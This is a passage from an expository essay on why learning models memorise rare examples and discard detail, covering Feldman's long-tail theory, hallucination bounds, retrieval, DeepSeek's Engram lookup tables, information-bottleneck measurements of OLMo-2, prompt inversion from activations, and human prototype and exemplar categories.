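Suppose a learner has 10,000 examples, in which 2,000 kinds appear once and 500 appear twice. The kinds seen once will then supply about 2 × 500/10,000, or 10%, of future cases. A learner that doesn't memorise them can lose up to about ten percentage points of accuracy. It would lose about nine points if it could guess among ten equally common labels, because a tenth of its guesses would be right, and about five points with two such labels. The number of kinds seen once gives a similar estimate for kinds the learner has never seen.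 These will supply about 2,000/10,000, or 20%, of future cases, and memorising cannot help with them.

Some of the 2,000 kinds seen once are more worth remembering than others. Feldman gives an extreme case, worked out here for a sample of 10,000 examples. Half of all cases come from 5,000 kinds that each make up one in 10,000 of the data. The other half come from 50 million kinds that each make up one in 100 million. The sample will contain about 1,840 of the first group exactly once, and about 5,000 of the second. Memorising the 1,840 prepares the learner for 18.4% of future cases, while memorising the 5,000 prepares it for 0.005%. If the learner could distinguish the two groups, it could forget the 5,000 with almost no loss of accuracy. But it has seen each of these kinds exactly once, so it has to memorise all 6,840 or so to benefit from the 1,840.

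When a training example is the only one of its kind, its given label is the best guess even if 10% of such labels are wrong. The most accurate learner therefore memorises the wrong labels along with the right ones. Memorising a wrong label can reduce accuracy on a common kind, where most of the other examples are labelled correctly.

Feldman's theorem puts a price on each example that the learner fails to fit:

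expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of examples seen once that the learner gets wrong).

Here τ is the share of future cases expected from a kind that has appeared once. Feldman calculated it for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/50,000, and 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten possible labels, a learner that ignored those examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate of 15%.

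How much accuracy a model loses by forgetting examples it saw only once depends on the data. It loses almost none if no kind of example has a frequency near one in n, so that every kind is either common or extremely rare. It also loses none if it can work out the answers from other examples. For instance, a network that has learned the rule for modular addition gains nothing by memorising a sum it saw once.

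### Taking the memorised images away

Feldman's proof concerns an idealised learner, so Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested it on image classifiers. They defined the memorisation of a training image as

P(right label | image in the training set) − P(right label | image left out),

where both probabilities refer to the network's answer for that same image. A typical picture of a bee scores near 0, because the other bees are enough to identify it. An image that the network only gets right after training on it scores near 1. The influence of a training image on a test image is the same difference, measured on the test image.

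Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images, because leaving out one image at a time would have required millions of training runs. Each image was missing from the training data of about 30% of the networks, so one set of runs gave estimates for every image.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6 points. The difference is modest, but it is more notable given that many of the memorised images were ambiguous or mislabelled.

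In a second test, Feldman and Zhang looked for individual training images that strongly affected whether a model classified particular test images correctly. In CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images. The pairs included 888 of the 10,000 test images, 774 of which depended strongly on just one training image. When models were trained without the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss. Each memorised image therefore helped with one or two similar images and little else, as Feldman's theory predicts.

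Some of these pairs are artefacts, because the training images with the highest influence were mostly near-duplicates of the test image or came from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the pairs had lower influence, and most of these showed similar but separate scenes. About 18,000 CIFAR-100 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, but at most 1,015 of them had a strong influence on any test image. With a larger test set, that number would probably have been higher.

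These results date from 2020 and come from networks much smaller than today's. Repeating the experiment on a large language model would require training it thousands of times, so the evidence for language models is less direct. For example, the edit that removed the weights OLMo-2 used for recitation also made it worse at answering factual questions from memory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model may also benefit from memorisation by combining rare things it has memorised separately. However, a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, cautions that it is unclear how far the proofs that memorisation is necessary apply to typical data.

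### Detail that has no bearing on the answer

Feldman's learner memorises labels, which are short. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) constructs tasks in which a learner must also store the rest of the example, even though most of it is irrelevant.

In one task, a learner must identify the class of a long string of bits. Strings in the same class have the same fixed values at a few positions, and the rest of their bits are random. If the learner has seen many strings from a class, it can compare them, keep the positions where they always agree and forget the others. If it has seen only one, any position could be one of the fixed ones.

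Suppose each string has 1,000 bits, 200 of them fixed by its class, and the learner has seen one string from each of 1,000 classes. A new string agrees with the stored string from its class at about 600 positions, the 200 fixed ones and half of the rest. It agrees with a string from another class at about 500, with a standard deviation of 16, so the right class is easy to identify. If the learner had kept only 100 bits of each string, the new string would match the one from its class at about 60 positions, and about 28 of the other classes would match at least as well by chance. The learner needs to store far more bits, although four fifths of what it stores is random. Brown and colleagues chose the number of fixed positions so that any learner with nearly the best possible accuracy must store a constant fraction of all the bits it has seen.

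Their other task is a simplified version of predicting the next token. Each class has a hidden string of d random bits. An example gives the beginning of the string, up to a random point, and asks for the next bit. A learner that has seen one example can't know which bit it will have to supply later, so it has to keep them all. Brown and colleagues proved that if its error is within ε of the best possible, it stores at least

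½(d + 1)(1 − h(2ε)) bits

about that example, where h(q) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability q. The first factor is the average length of the example. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the learner must keep at least 430 of about 500 bits.

Brown and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on artificial data of the first type. They then used the classifiers' answers to reconstruct the single examples, and recovered over 97% of the bits on average. This is a problem for privacy because the examples a learner most needs to memorise are unique, such as the record of a person with an unusual medical history. Training methods that limit the influence of any one example reduce the risk, but would make the model less accurate on such cases.

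As a learner sees more data, it needs to store less irrelevant detail. With enough examples of every class, it can identify the fixed positions and make its model far smaller. Memorising therefore suits a class with few examples, and averaging suits one with many. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends the argument to other tasks in which only one example is relevant to a question. But these proofs treat classes as independent of one another, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language. For example, someone who reads a single sentence about an unfamiliar bird already knows from other birds that its colour matters and the day of the week doesn't.

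### Invented birthdays

A model can't work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays, the way it can guess some facts about an unfamiliar bird from other birds. Averaging over birthdays teaches it that a birthday is a date and that all dates are about equally common. It can then produce a plausible birthday for anyone, with a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July (or 7 March, if it put the month before the day), 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

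Kalai and colleagues derived a lower limit on how often a model makes such mistakes. Let s be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Let E be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. The bound needs only a weak version of this. For all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution. If the two totals differed, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would reduce the next-token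 loss, so training should bring δ close to zero.

With s = 20%, δ = 0 and a billion training examples, the error rate for birthdays is at least 18.9%. With ten million examples, the lower bound is 15.3%. With 10,000, the bound is negative, so it doesn't constrain the error rate.

A model could memorise every fact it saw once and still make these errors, because they concern facts it never saw. The Good–Turing estimate links the share s to how often such unseen facts come up. In the sample with 2,000 kinds seen once, 20% of future cases belonged to kinds missing from the sample. Another 10% belonged to the kinds seen once, and a model that didn't memorise those would get most of them wrong too. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated learner can keep its error rate close to s, provided it retains the answers it has seen, so the limit is nearly exact.

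The proof assumes that the right answers are random and independent, that the training data contain no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data. Errors in the data and varied wordings would probably raise the error rate. Patterns in the answers would lower it, so the limit doesn't apply to facts that a model could work out. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the first version of the result, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), needs an extra assumption about how probability is spread over the facts. Without it, that version gives no useful limit once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen facts.

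The limit also applies only to a model that imitates its training text. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no such errors, but it is badly calibrated in the sense of δ, because it gives that reply far more often than the reply appears in the text. Further training can make a model more like this program. Kalai and colleagues argue that popular tests discourage this, since nine of the ten they examined give no credit for declining to answer. They propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 90% likely to be right.

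### Looking things up

A system can also avoid inventing a fact by looking it up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The model then represents the detail in its activations, so its weights don't have to store the detail, only the ability to read it.

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) found that retrieval can help even with facts that a model has already memorised. A model that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" can usually say whom Plato taught, but it often fails when asked who taught Aristotle if its training text never stated the fact in reverse. It answers easily when the sentence is in its prompt. The weights contain the fact, but in a form tied to the kind of question that training rewarded.

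Researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 20,000 invented relations between 1,000 entities, along with the reverse of all but 200 of these relations. The models learned the forward relations and could reverse a relation given in the prompt, but they scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. A second group of models also received a few earlier documents, at least one of them relevant, in both training and testing, and did very well on the same reversals. Irrelevant documents hardly helped, so the extra text alone does not explain the improvement.

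The researchers chose the documents themselves, which removes the hardest part of retrieval. The models also had to learn how to use what they retrieved. When no single training document showed a relation together with its reverse, the models with retrieval answered only about 12% of the missing reversals correctly. Retrieval helped only slightly on a set of more natural sentences. It also helped in a maze task, but performance was still far from perfect.

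The maze task copies experiments on rats from the 1920s to 1940s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they were hungry later, they ran straight to the food, so they had remembered where it was even though this was of no use to them when they first explored. Later studies found that damage to the region around the hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores memories of events, impairs this ability in some cases.

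The idea of two separate stores goes back to complementary learning systems, a 1995 theory by McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly. In this theory, the hippocampus records individual experiences quickly, while the neocortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. If the neocortex changed its connections enough to record each event at once, it would disturb what it had learned from earlier ones. The hippocampus therefore replays its memories, and the neocortex takes them in gradually. Sun and colleagues added in 2023 that the brain should transfer only what helps generalisation, because copying the unpredictable part of an experience into the neocortex would make its predictions worse. A brain with both stores could therefore combine the memorising that Feldman describes with the forgetting that Karpathy describes.

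### A lookup table inside the model

Engram, a design from the company DeepSeek, keeps some detail in a large table inside the model, whereas retrieval keeps it in documents outside. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that an ordinary transformer uses several early layers just to recognise a common name that spans several tokens. A table could supply the same information in one step.

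At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and, separately, the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. A fixed formula turns each sequence into a row number in each of several tables, and Engram joins the vectors from those rows into one. There are far more possible sequences than rows, so unrelated sequences sometimes share a row, but they are unlikely to do so in every table.

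The same words can mean different things, so Engram compares what it has looked up with the model's current activations. It multiplies the result by a gate between 0 and 1,

α = σ(h · k/√d),

where h is the current activation vector and k a vector computed from the looked-up one, both scaled to length √d. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With vectors of 2,500 numbers, a cosine of 0.1 between h and k gives a gate of 0.993, and a cosine of −0.1 gives 0.007. After "hot dog" in a sentence about lunch, the gate should open, while in one about a panting spaniel it should stay nearly closed. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that the gates tend to open for names and fixed phrases.

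Cheng and colleagues tested Engram tables in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. They replaced some of the experts with tables while keeping the total number of weights and the computation per token the same. The loss was lowest when the tables took 20% to 25% of the weights not used for any given token. In the larger of the two model sizes, it fell from 1.7248 without tables to 1.7109. The loss rose again when the tables took a larger share, because a table cannot replace computation.

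In a comparison of models with 27 billion weights, Engram raised scores by 3.4 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 5.0 points on BIG-Bench Hard. It also raised accuracy at retrieving several facts from a long prompt from 84.2% to 97.0%. Cheng and colleagues explain that the early layers no longer have to reconstruct familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning and more attention for distant text. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the models were the same size, so the gains are unlikely to come from extra storage alone. The results give some support to Karpathy's idea of separating knowledge from thinking, though the best mixture still left most of the idle weights to the experts.

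DeepSeek has since built Engram into a much larger model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes two modules with 196 billion weights in total, which also look up sequences of four tokens. Because the row numbers depend only on the text, the system can fetch the rows from cheaper memory before the model needs them. In the January tests, moving a table of 100 billion weights to cheaper memory slowed the model by less than 3%.

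Engram resembles the hippocampus less than the comparison suggests. Gradient descent trains its rows together with the rest of the model, so a row for a common phrase combines what is learned from the phrase's many occurrences, as word2vec does for single words. A phrase that occurs once changes only its own few rows in the tables, and later text changes those rows only if it contains the phrase or happens to share a row. The tables can therefore keep a rare detail from being averaged away, but they index it by two to four neighbouring tokens and cannot return the passage it came from.

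## Pre-training measured as lossy compression

Most of the evidence about lost detail so far comes from what models can recite or answer. Conklin and colleagues looked for the loss in the activations of OLMo-2 7B, using versions saved throughout pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict general text. They report that the activations first gain information about the text and then lose much of what does not help to predict what follows. This revives a theory of neural networks that researchers have disputed since 2017, largely because activations are lists of very precise numbers, and it is hard to measure how much information such lists contain.

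### Rate, distortion and the information bottleneck

Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 work, concerns how few bits a description needs if it may contain some error. The number of bits is the rate, and the error is the distortion. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin gives the example of a phone photo that would take up about 25 megabytes as raw pixels but takes about 3 as a JPEG, so the rate falls to about an eighth.

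In the information bottleneck, which Tishby and others introduced in 1999, the distortion is the information about a chosen target that a representation fails to keep. If X is the input, Y the target and Z the representation, the best representation minimises

I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z),

where I is mutual information and β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the target is worth. Conklin and colleagues call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity. As *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) notes, this is lossy compression with logarithmic loss as the distortion, and language models train on the same kind of loss. Each bit about the next token that a representation lacks adds one bit to the lowest loss that predictions from it can reach.

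The hidden word is again "cherry", "strawberry", "digital" or "information". The target is whether its topic is fruit, so only one of the word's 2 bits matters. The table compares four representations, and a lower value of the objective is better.

| What Z records | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Objective, β = 0.5 | Objective, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The topic | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
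| First or second word of its topic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The exact word | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The best representation records nothing if β is below 1 and the topic if β is above 1. Recording the exact word is never best, because it takes one more bit than recording the topic and adds no information about the target. A representation that records the topic correctly 89% of the time has 0.5 bits of information about the input and 0.5 bits about the target.

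Researchers plot these two quantities against each other on a graph called the information plane. In this example, the best representations lie on a diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Beyond that point, extra information about the input adds none about the target, so the line is flat.

### The dispute over two phases

Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that the layers of a trained network approach this best possible curve. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tested the idea on small networks that sorted 4,096 equally likely patterns into two classes. Identifying a pattern takes 12 bits, and identifying its class takes about 1. To measure the information in a layer, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each output fell into.

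During the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the class. Over the next several thousand passes, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this second phase to the randomness of training. Each update uses a random sample of examples, and once the network fits most examples, the updates mainly shift the weights at random. They believed that the resulting compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit. But when they trained on only 5% of the examples, the layers also lost information about the class during this phase.

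*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) traced the second phase to the function each neuron applied to its input. The 2017 networks used tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh, and the input is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2.

| Weight | Outputs for inputs 1 and 2 | Information in the bins |
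|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.02 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0.76 and 0.96 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 0.995 and 0.99999 | 1 bit |

With the smallest weight, the outputs for 1 and 2 share a bin, so the bin shows only whether the input is positive or negative. With a weight of 1, the four outputs fall in separate bins. With a weight of 3, the outputs for 1 and 2 both fall in the top bin. Weights tend to grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls, even though the only change is that the neuron multiplies its input by a larger number.

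ReLU, another common function, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It has no upper limit, so a weight of 3 gives distinct outputs of 3 and 6. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU in the 2017 networks, the ReLU layers gained information about the input throughout training. The two functions differed in the same way on images of handwritten digits. Tanh networks also compressed when every update used all the training examples, so compression doesn't require random sampling.

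Saxe and colleagues then found that compression and generalisation can occur separately. Some networks generalised well without compressing, and tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns overfitted while compressing. In another test, a network received 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that did not. Its total information about the inputs did not fall, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. The fall happened while the network was learning to use the relevant inputs, so a network can lose irrelevant detail without a separate compression phase.

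More fundamentally, binning treats different outputs, such as 0.995 and 0.99999, as the same, even though the exact output still identifies the input. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in a tanh network without randomness, almost any choice of weights gives every pattern its own activations. The true information about the 4,096 patterns is then always 12 bits, and estimates with finer bins approach that figure. The falling estimates of 2017 therefore cannot have measured a fall in mutual information.

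Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the estimates measured clustering, meaning that the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together. They added a little random noise to every neuron, which makes nearby activations hard to tell apart, so that mutual information would depend on the distances between them. The information then fell whenever the clusters tightened. A network whose training discouraged tight clusters showed almost no compression but classified 98% of new patterns correctly, compared with 97% for the one that compressed. One percentage point is weak evidence that compression does harm, but the result is a clear counterexample to the claim that generalisation requires compression.

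Compression can also occur without tanh. Goldfeld and colleagues built a small example, using a variant of ReLU, in which the activations clustered and the information fell. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes later work by Gabrié and others that found compression in ReLU networks when the task included irrelevant information.

### Measuring a language model

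Conklin and colleagues describe the 2017 measurements as if they came from handwritten digits, but Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used digits only to study the gradients. Their binning method would be impractical for a language model. The largest OLMo-2 model, with 32 billion weights, has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, and storing the bins for every layer would take too much memory. Fine bins would also be uninformative, because with so many numbers almost every input would have its own combination of bins. This happened to nearly all of the 10,000 test images when Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron in a network that classified digits.

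Conklin and colleagues instead used soft entropy, a method Conklin introduced in *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). It scales each activation vector to length 1, so that only the direction matters, and calculates the vector's cosine with each of 100 fixed random directions. It then converts the cosines into 100 shares that add up to 1, with the largest shares for the nearest directions. Finally, it averages the shares over all positions in the text, and the entropy of the resulting distribution shows how widely the activations spread.

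To estimate the information about the current token, the method repeats this for each token. If activations for "dog" point in similar directions, their distribution has a lower entropy than the distribution for all tokens. The estimate is the overall entropy minus the average entropy for individual tokens. For example, suppose there are four reference directions and two equally common tokens. The average shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for one token, and 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 for the other. Each distribution has an entropy of 1.357 bits. The combined distribution is 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, with an entropy of 1.722 bits, so the estimated information is 0.365 bits.

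If the two tokens always produce different vectors, the exact information is 1 bit. The estimate is lower because the estimation method blurs the vectors, much as noise or wide bins would. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are not the true entropies of the activations. They intend the figures for comparisons on the same text.

Ideally, X would be all the text before a position and Y all the text after it. Almost every long passage is unique, though, so there would be nothing to average over. Conklin and colleagues therefore labelled each position with only a few tokens. In the shortest version, X is the current token and Y the next one, and the longer versions use two, three or four tokens on each side. The text came from 10,000 passages of C4, a large collection of web pages, with up to 512 tokens each. They summarise closeness to the ideal by

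optimality = I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z).

For the hidden word, a representation of the topic has an optimality of 1, and a representation of the exact word has 0.5.

### What happened during training

Early in the pre-training of OLMo-2 7B, expressivity rose steeply. Later, with single-token labels, complexity fell while expressivity stayed about the same, so the ratio of expressivity to complexity rose towards 1. This slow second phase began around when the loss on C4 started to level off, and it took up most of the training. Halving the number of reference directions or using other texts changed the values but not the pattern.

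With longer labels, the ratio came closer to 1, but expressivity fell along with complexity. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this is because the text before and after a point is so similar in kind that a model can hardly lose information about one without losing information about the other. The idea that the second phase removes irrelevant detail therefore fits the single-token results best, because with longer labels the model also loses some information about the text it has to predict.

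OLMo-2 32B followed much the same path. The version with 1 billion weights completed the first phase, but its measurements then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the ideal line. The larger models compressed more, whereas the smallest should have lost the most detail if limited capacity were the cause. At least for the activations, this favours training over limited capacity as the explanation for lost detail.

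Size alone doesn't explain the results, because other model families show a different pattern. Pythia 1.4B compressed late in its training, while the larger Pythia 6.9B was still gaining information at the end. Conklin and colleagues suggest that Pythia 6.9B had not trained for long enough, and that Pythia 1.4B compressed better than OLMo-2 1B because it had much less text to compress. Pythia 1.4B was trained on roughly 210 tokens per weight, compared with 43 for Pythia 6.9B and 4,000 for OLMo-2 1B. This explanation works only if both too little and too much text can prevent compression, and a handful of models that also differ in other ways are not enough to test that.

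Finished open models from several families were close to the line and to one another. Conklin and colleagues take this as evidence that compression is general to deep learning. But these models are all transformers trained largely on web text, so the result could also reflect their shared design and data.

### Compression, preferences and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared their measurements with the average scores of 47 open models on six benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. The table gives the rank correlations, where the first three measures use single-token labels.

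| Measure | Correlation with benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Complexity, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
| Expressivity, I(Y;Z) | 0.08 |
| Optimality, I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Models with less information about the current token tended to score higher, and the ratio predicted scores better than either of its parts. However, the 47 models come from six families, and they are not independent observations because models in a family share much of their training data and design. Newer models may also score better for many reasons unrelated to compression. Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations adjusted for the number of weights, but these don't account for data quality or training method. They suggest that developers could use the ratio to decide when to stop pre-training, but they have not yet tested this.

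The best predictor of performance was preference information, which has little to do with compression. The researchers took 10,000 samples from the Tulu collection, each with a prompt, one answer that raters preferred and one they rejected. They labelled the activations "preferred" or "rejected" and estimated the mutual information between activations and label as before. This estimate is high if preferred and rejected answers tend to produce activations in different directions. A high correlation with performance therefore means that good models keep more of this distinction, not that they keep less information overall.

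Part of this correlation is unsurprising. Conklin and colleagues note that the preferred answers in Tulu are often the more relevant or correct ones. A model that separates them from the rejected answers can probably also tell right answers from wrong ones on a benchmark. Preference information also predicted scores on the instruction-following benchmark (0.39), while optimality did not (0.07). Llama models and Gemma 3 had more preference information after they were trained to follow instructions, but earlier Gemma models showed no consistent change.

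### Problems with the bound and the labels

Conklin and colleagues treat a ratio of 1 as the limit, but the best achievable ratio may be much lower. In the hidden word example, the topic determined the answer. Suppose the target is instead whether "pie" comes next, which it does after 90% of fruit words and 10% of the others. Recording the topic still takes 1 bit, but now gives only 0.53 bits about the target. No representation could give more than 0.64 bits about the target for each bit about the input, so even a perfectly efficient one would look wasteful by this measure.

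The researchers say that their straight line is generally looser than the true limit, which they could not compute for vocabularies of more than about 50,000 tokens. They use the line because their models stay far below the point where the true limit flattens. That answers the objection about the flat part, but the true limit can also be lower than the line before that point, as in the "pie" example. A model's distance from the line therefore doesn't show how far it is from optimal, so the calculation can't establish that the model is "optimally compressed".

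Because the labels are short, even the straight line is an unreliable limit. I(Y;Z) can't exceed I(X;Z) if all of Z's information about Y comes from X, but the activations at "the" depend on all the earlier text, not only on "the". If every position in a sample had "the" as its current token, X would never vary and I(X;Z) would be zero, but the activations could still help predict the next word. Some of the models' four-token estimates cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to noise.

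Long labels have a different problem. If every four-token label occurred only once in the sample, the entropy for each label would be the entropy of the shares at a single position, whether the label came from the text before that position or after it. The two estimates would be identical, and the ratio would be exactly 1 for any model, even one with random weights. Rare labels therefore push the ratio towards 1, which may be part of the reason it was higher for longer labels.

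Conklin and colleagues recognise that four-token labels are too rare for reliable estimates. But their comparison of model sizes uses three-token labels, many of which probably occur only once or twice in a sample of at most 5 million tokens. The single-token results for OLMo-2 7B are the best evidence for a second phase, because most of the tokens in the sample occur many times.

Finally, the method uses 100 reference directions, so its estimate can't exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Picking out one token from GPT-2's vocabulary can take up to 15.6 bits. The highest single-token complexity of any finished model was 0.15 of the 6.6-bit maximum, or about 1 bit, but other experiments show that the activations contain far more information about the current token.

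### Activations that identify the prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a language model's activations lose no information about its prompt. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a transformer is injective with probability 1. Injective here means that two different prompts never produce exactly the same activations at their last token, even if the prompts differ only in their first word.

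The proof treats the distance between the two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. The parts of a transformer are smooth in a strong mathematical sense, so this distance is zero either for all possible weights or only on a vanishingly thin set of them. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first possibility by showing that some weights separate the prompts, for example weights that make the last position attend to the first word that differs. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the thin set, just as a random point on a page has zero probability of lying exactly on a given line. Gradient descent also has zero probability of moving the weights into that set.

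The argument requires smooth neuron functions, which excludes plain ReLU, and numbers with unlimited precision. Real computers round, so a vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each has only 65,536 bits. A token from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 can take 17 bits, so a prompt of 4,000 tokens can take about 68,000. There are therefore more possible prompts of that length than possible vectors, and some prompts would have to share one. Sharing seems to be extremely rare for ordinary prompts, though. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations for 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no matches. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last, far above their threshold of 0.000001 for a match.

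Nikolaou and colleagues also developed SIPIT, a program that recovers the prompt from a model's activations. Starting at the first position, it tries tokens until one produces the observed activations, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. In GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. SIPIT needs the model's weights and the activations at every position, which makes the task much easier than using the last position alone. The theorem implies that the last position is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a practical standard, counting a model as invertible if someone can find a way to invert it.

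These results concern activations, not weights. The Hamburg data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model's weights are not personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues don't dispute this, but argue that a company that stores activations is in effect storing its users' text.

### How a representation can be exact and coarse at once

The injectivity result is compatible with the claim that models compress because the two measurements use different resolutions. Suppose a model represents each of the four words with a single number.

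| Word | Number |
|---|---|
| cherry | 1.001 |
| strawberry | 0.999 |
| digital | −0.999 |
| information | −1.001 |

All four numbers are different, so the representation is injective. With exact numbers, it contains 2 bits of information about the word and has an optimality of 0.5. Rounding the numbers to one decimal place leaves only the topic, so the representation then contains 1 bit about the word and has an optimality of 1. Whether it counts as perfectly compressed or half wasted therefore depends on the rounding.

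Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SIPIT can tolerate noise up to half the smallest distance between candidate tokens' activations at the same position. In this example, "cherry" and "strawberry" are 0.002 apart, so SIPIT is safe if the noise is below 0.001. The topic can still be recovered when the noise is almost a thousand times as large.

A later layer that multiplies the number by a moderate weight can easily respond to the topic. To distinguish "cherry" from "strawberry", it would have to subtract 1 and multiply the remainder by a large number, which would also magnify interference from other features in the same vector. If no later layer does this, the difference has almost no effect on the model's predictions, even though a program such as SIPIT can find it. A useful measurement would therefore count how much information survives at the resolution that later layers use.

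Soft entropy doesn't measure that resolution. Conklin and colleagues chose how sharply it distinguishes directions to compare models with vectors of different lengths, not by testing which differences affect a model's output. A more direct test would be to add noise of different sizes to the activations and measure the loss. Goldfeld and colleagues did something similar with their digit classifiers, although they trained a separate network for each level of noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the networks averaged 51 errors, compared with 50 without noise. At 0.2 they averaged 86, and at 0.5 about 2,200. These networks could therefore do their task without relying on differences much smaller than 0.1.

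Language models may need finer differences because they sometimes have to copy a name or telephone number exactly. Transformers have residual connections, which add each layer's result to its input instead of replacing the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work suggesting that this tends to inhibit compression, and that even late layers contain rich information beyond what is needed for the prediction. Attention can also fetch a detail from the position where it occurred, so the activations at the last position don't have to hold every digit in an easily readable form. A model can therefore copy a number perfectly even if a coarse measurement of its activations, averaged over all layers and positions, finds only about 1 bit of information about each token.

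## Categories in people and in language models

Conklin and colleagues judged the information a model discards by whether it helps predict text. Human categories offer another standard, because people also form general concepts from particular examples, and psychologists have recorded which things people group together. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025) compared language models with some of these records and concluded that models compress more aggressively than people, who keep more of the meaning. Psychologists had already debated for decades whether people store an average of their examples or the examples themselves.

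### An average that nobody had seen

In a 1968 experiment, Posner and Keele taught people to sort dot patterns into categories. They made the patterns in each category by shifting the dots of an original pattern, the prototype, which they left out of the training. People still classified the prototype very accurately. In experiments of this kind, people classify the prototype about as well as the patterns they practised, and do somewhat worse on new distortions of it. Macmillan's psychology textbook chapter *Chapter 1. Concepts* explains such results by saying that people generate an abstract version of what they have seen.

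Posner and Keele were more cautious, and their abstract left open whether people form the abstraction while learning or only when they first see the prototype. Rosch and Mervis pointed out another limit of this research, which is that experimenters had deliberately built the categories around prototypes. Everyday categories need not have an average that matters.

### Storing the average or the instances

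In prototype theory, people store something like the average of a category's members. In exemplar theory, which Medin and Schaffer developed in 1978, people store the members themselves and compare new things with them. Flannagan (1986) lists a third possibility, that people store how often each feature occurs.

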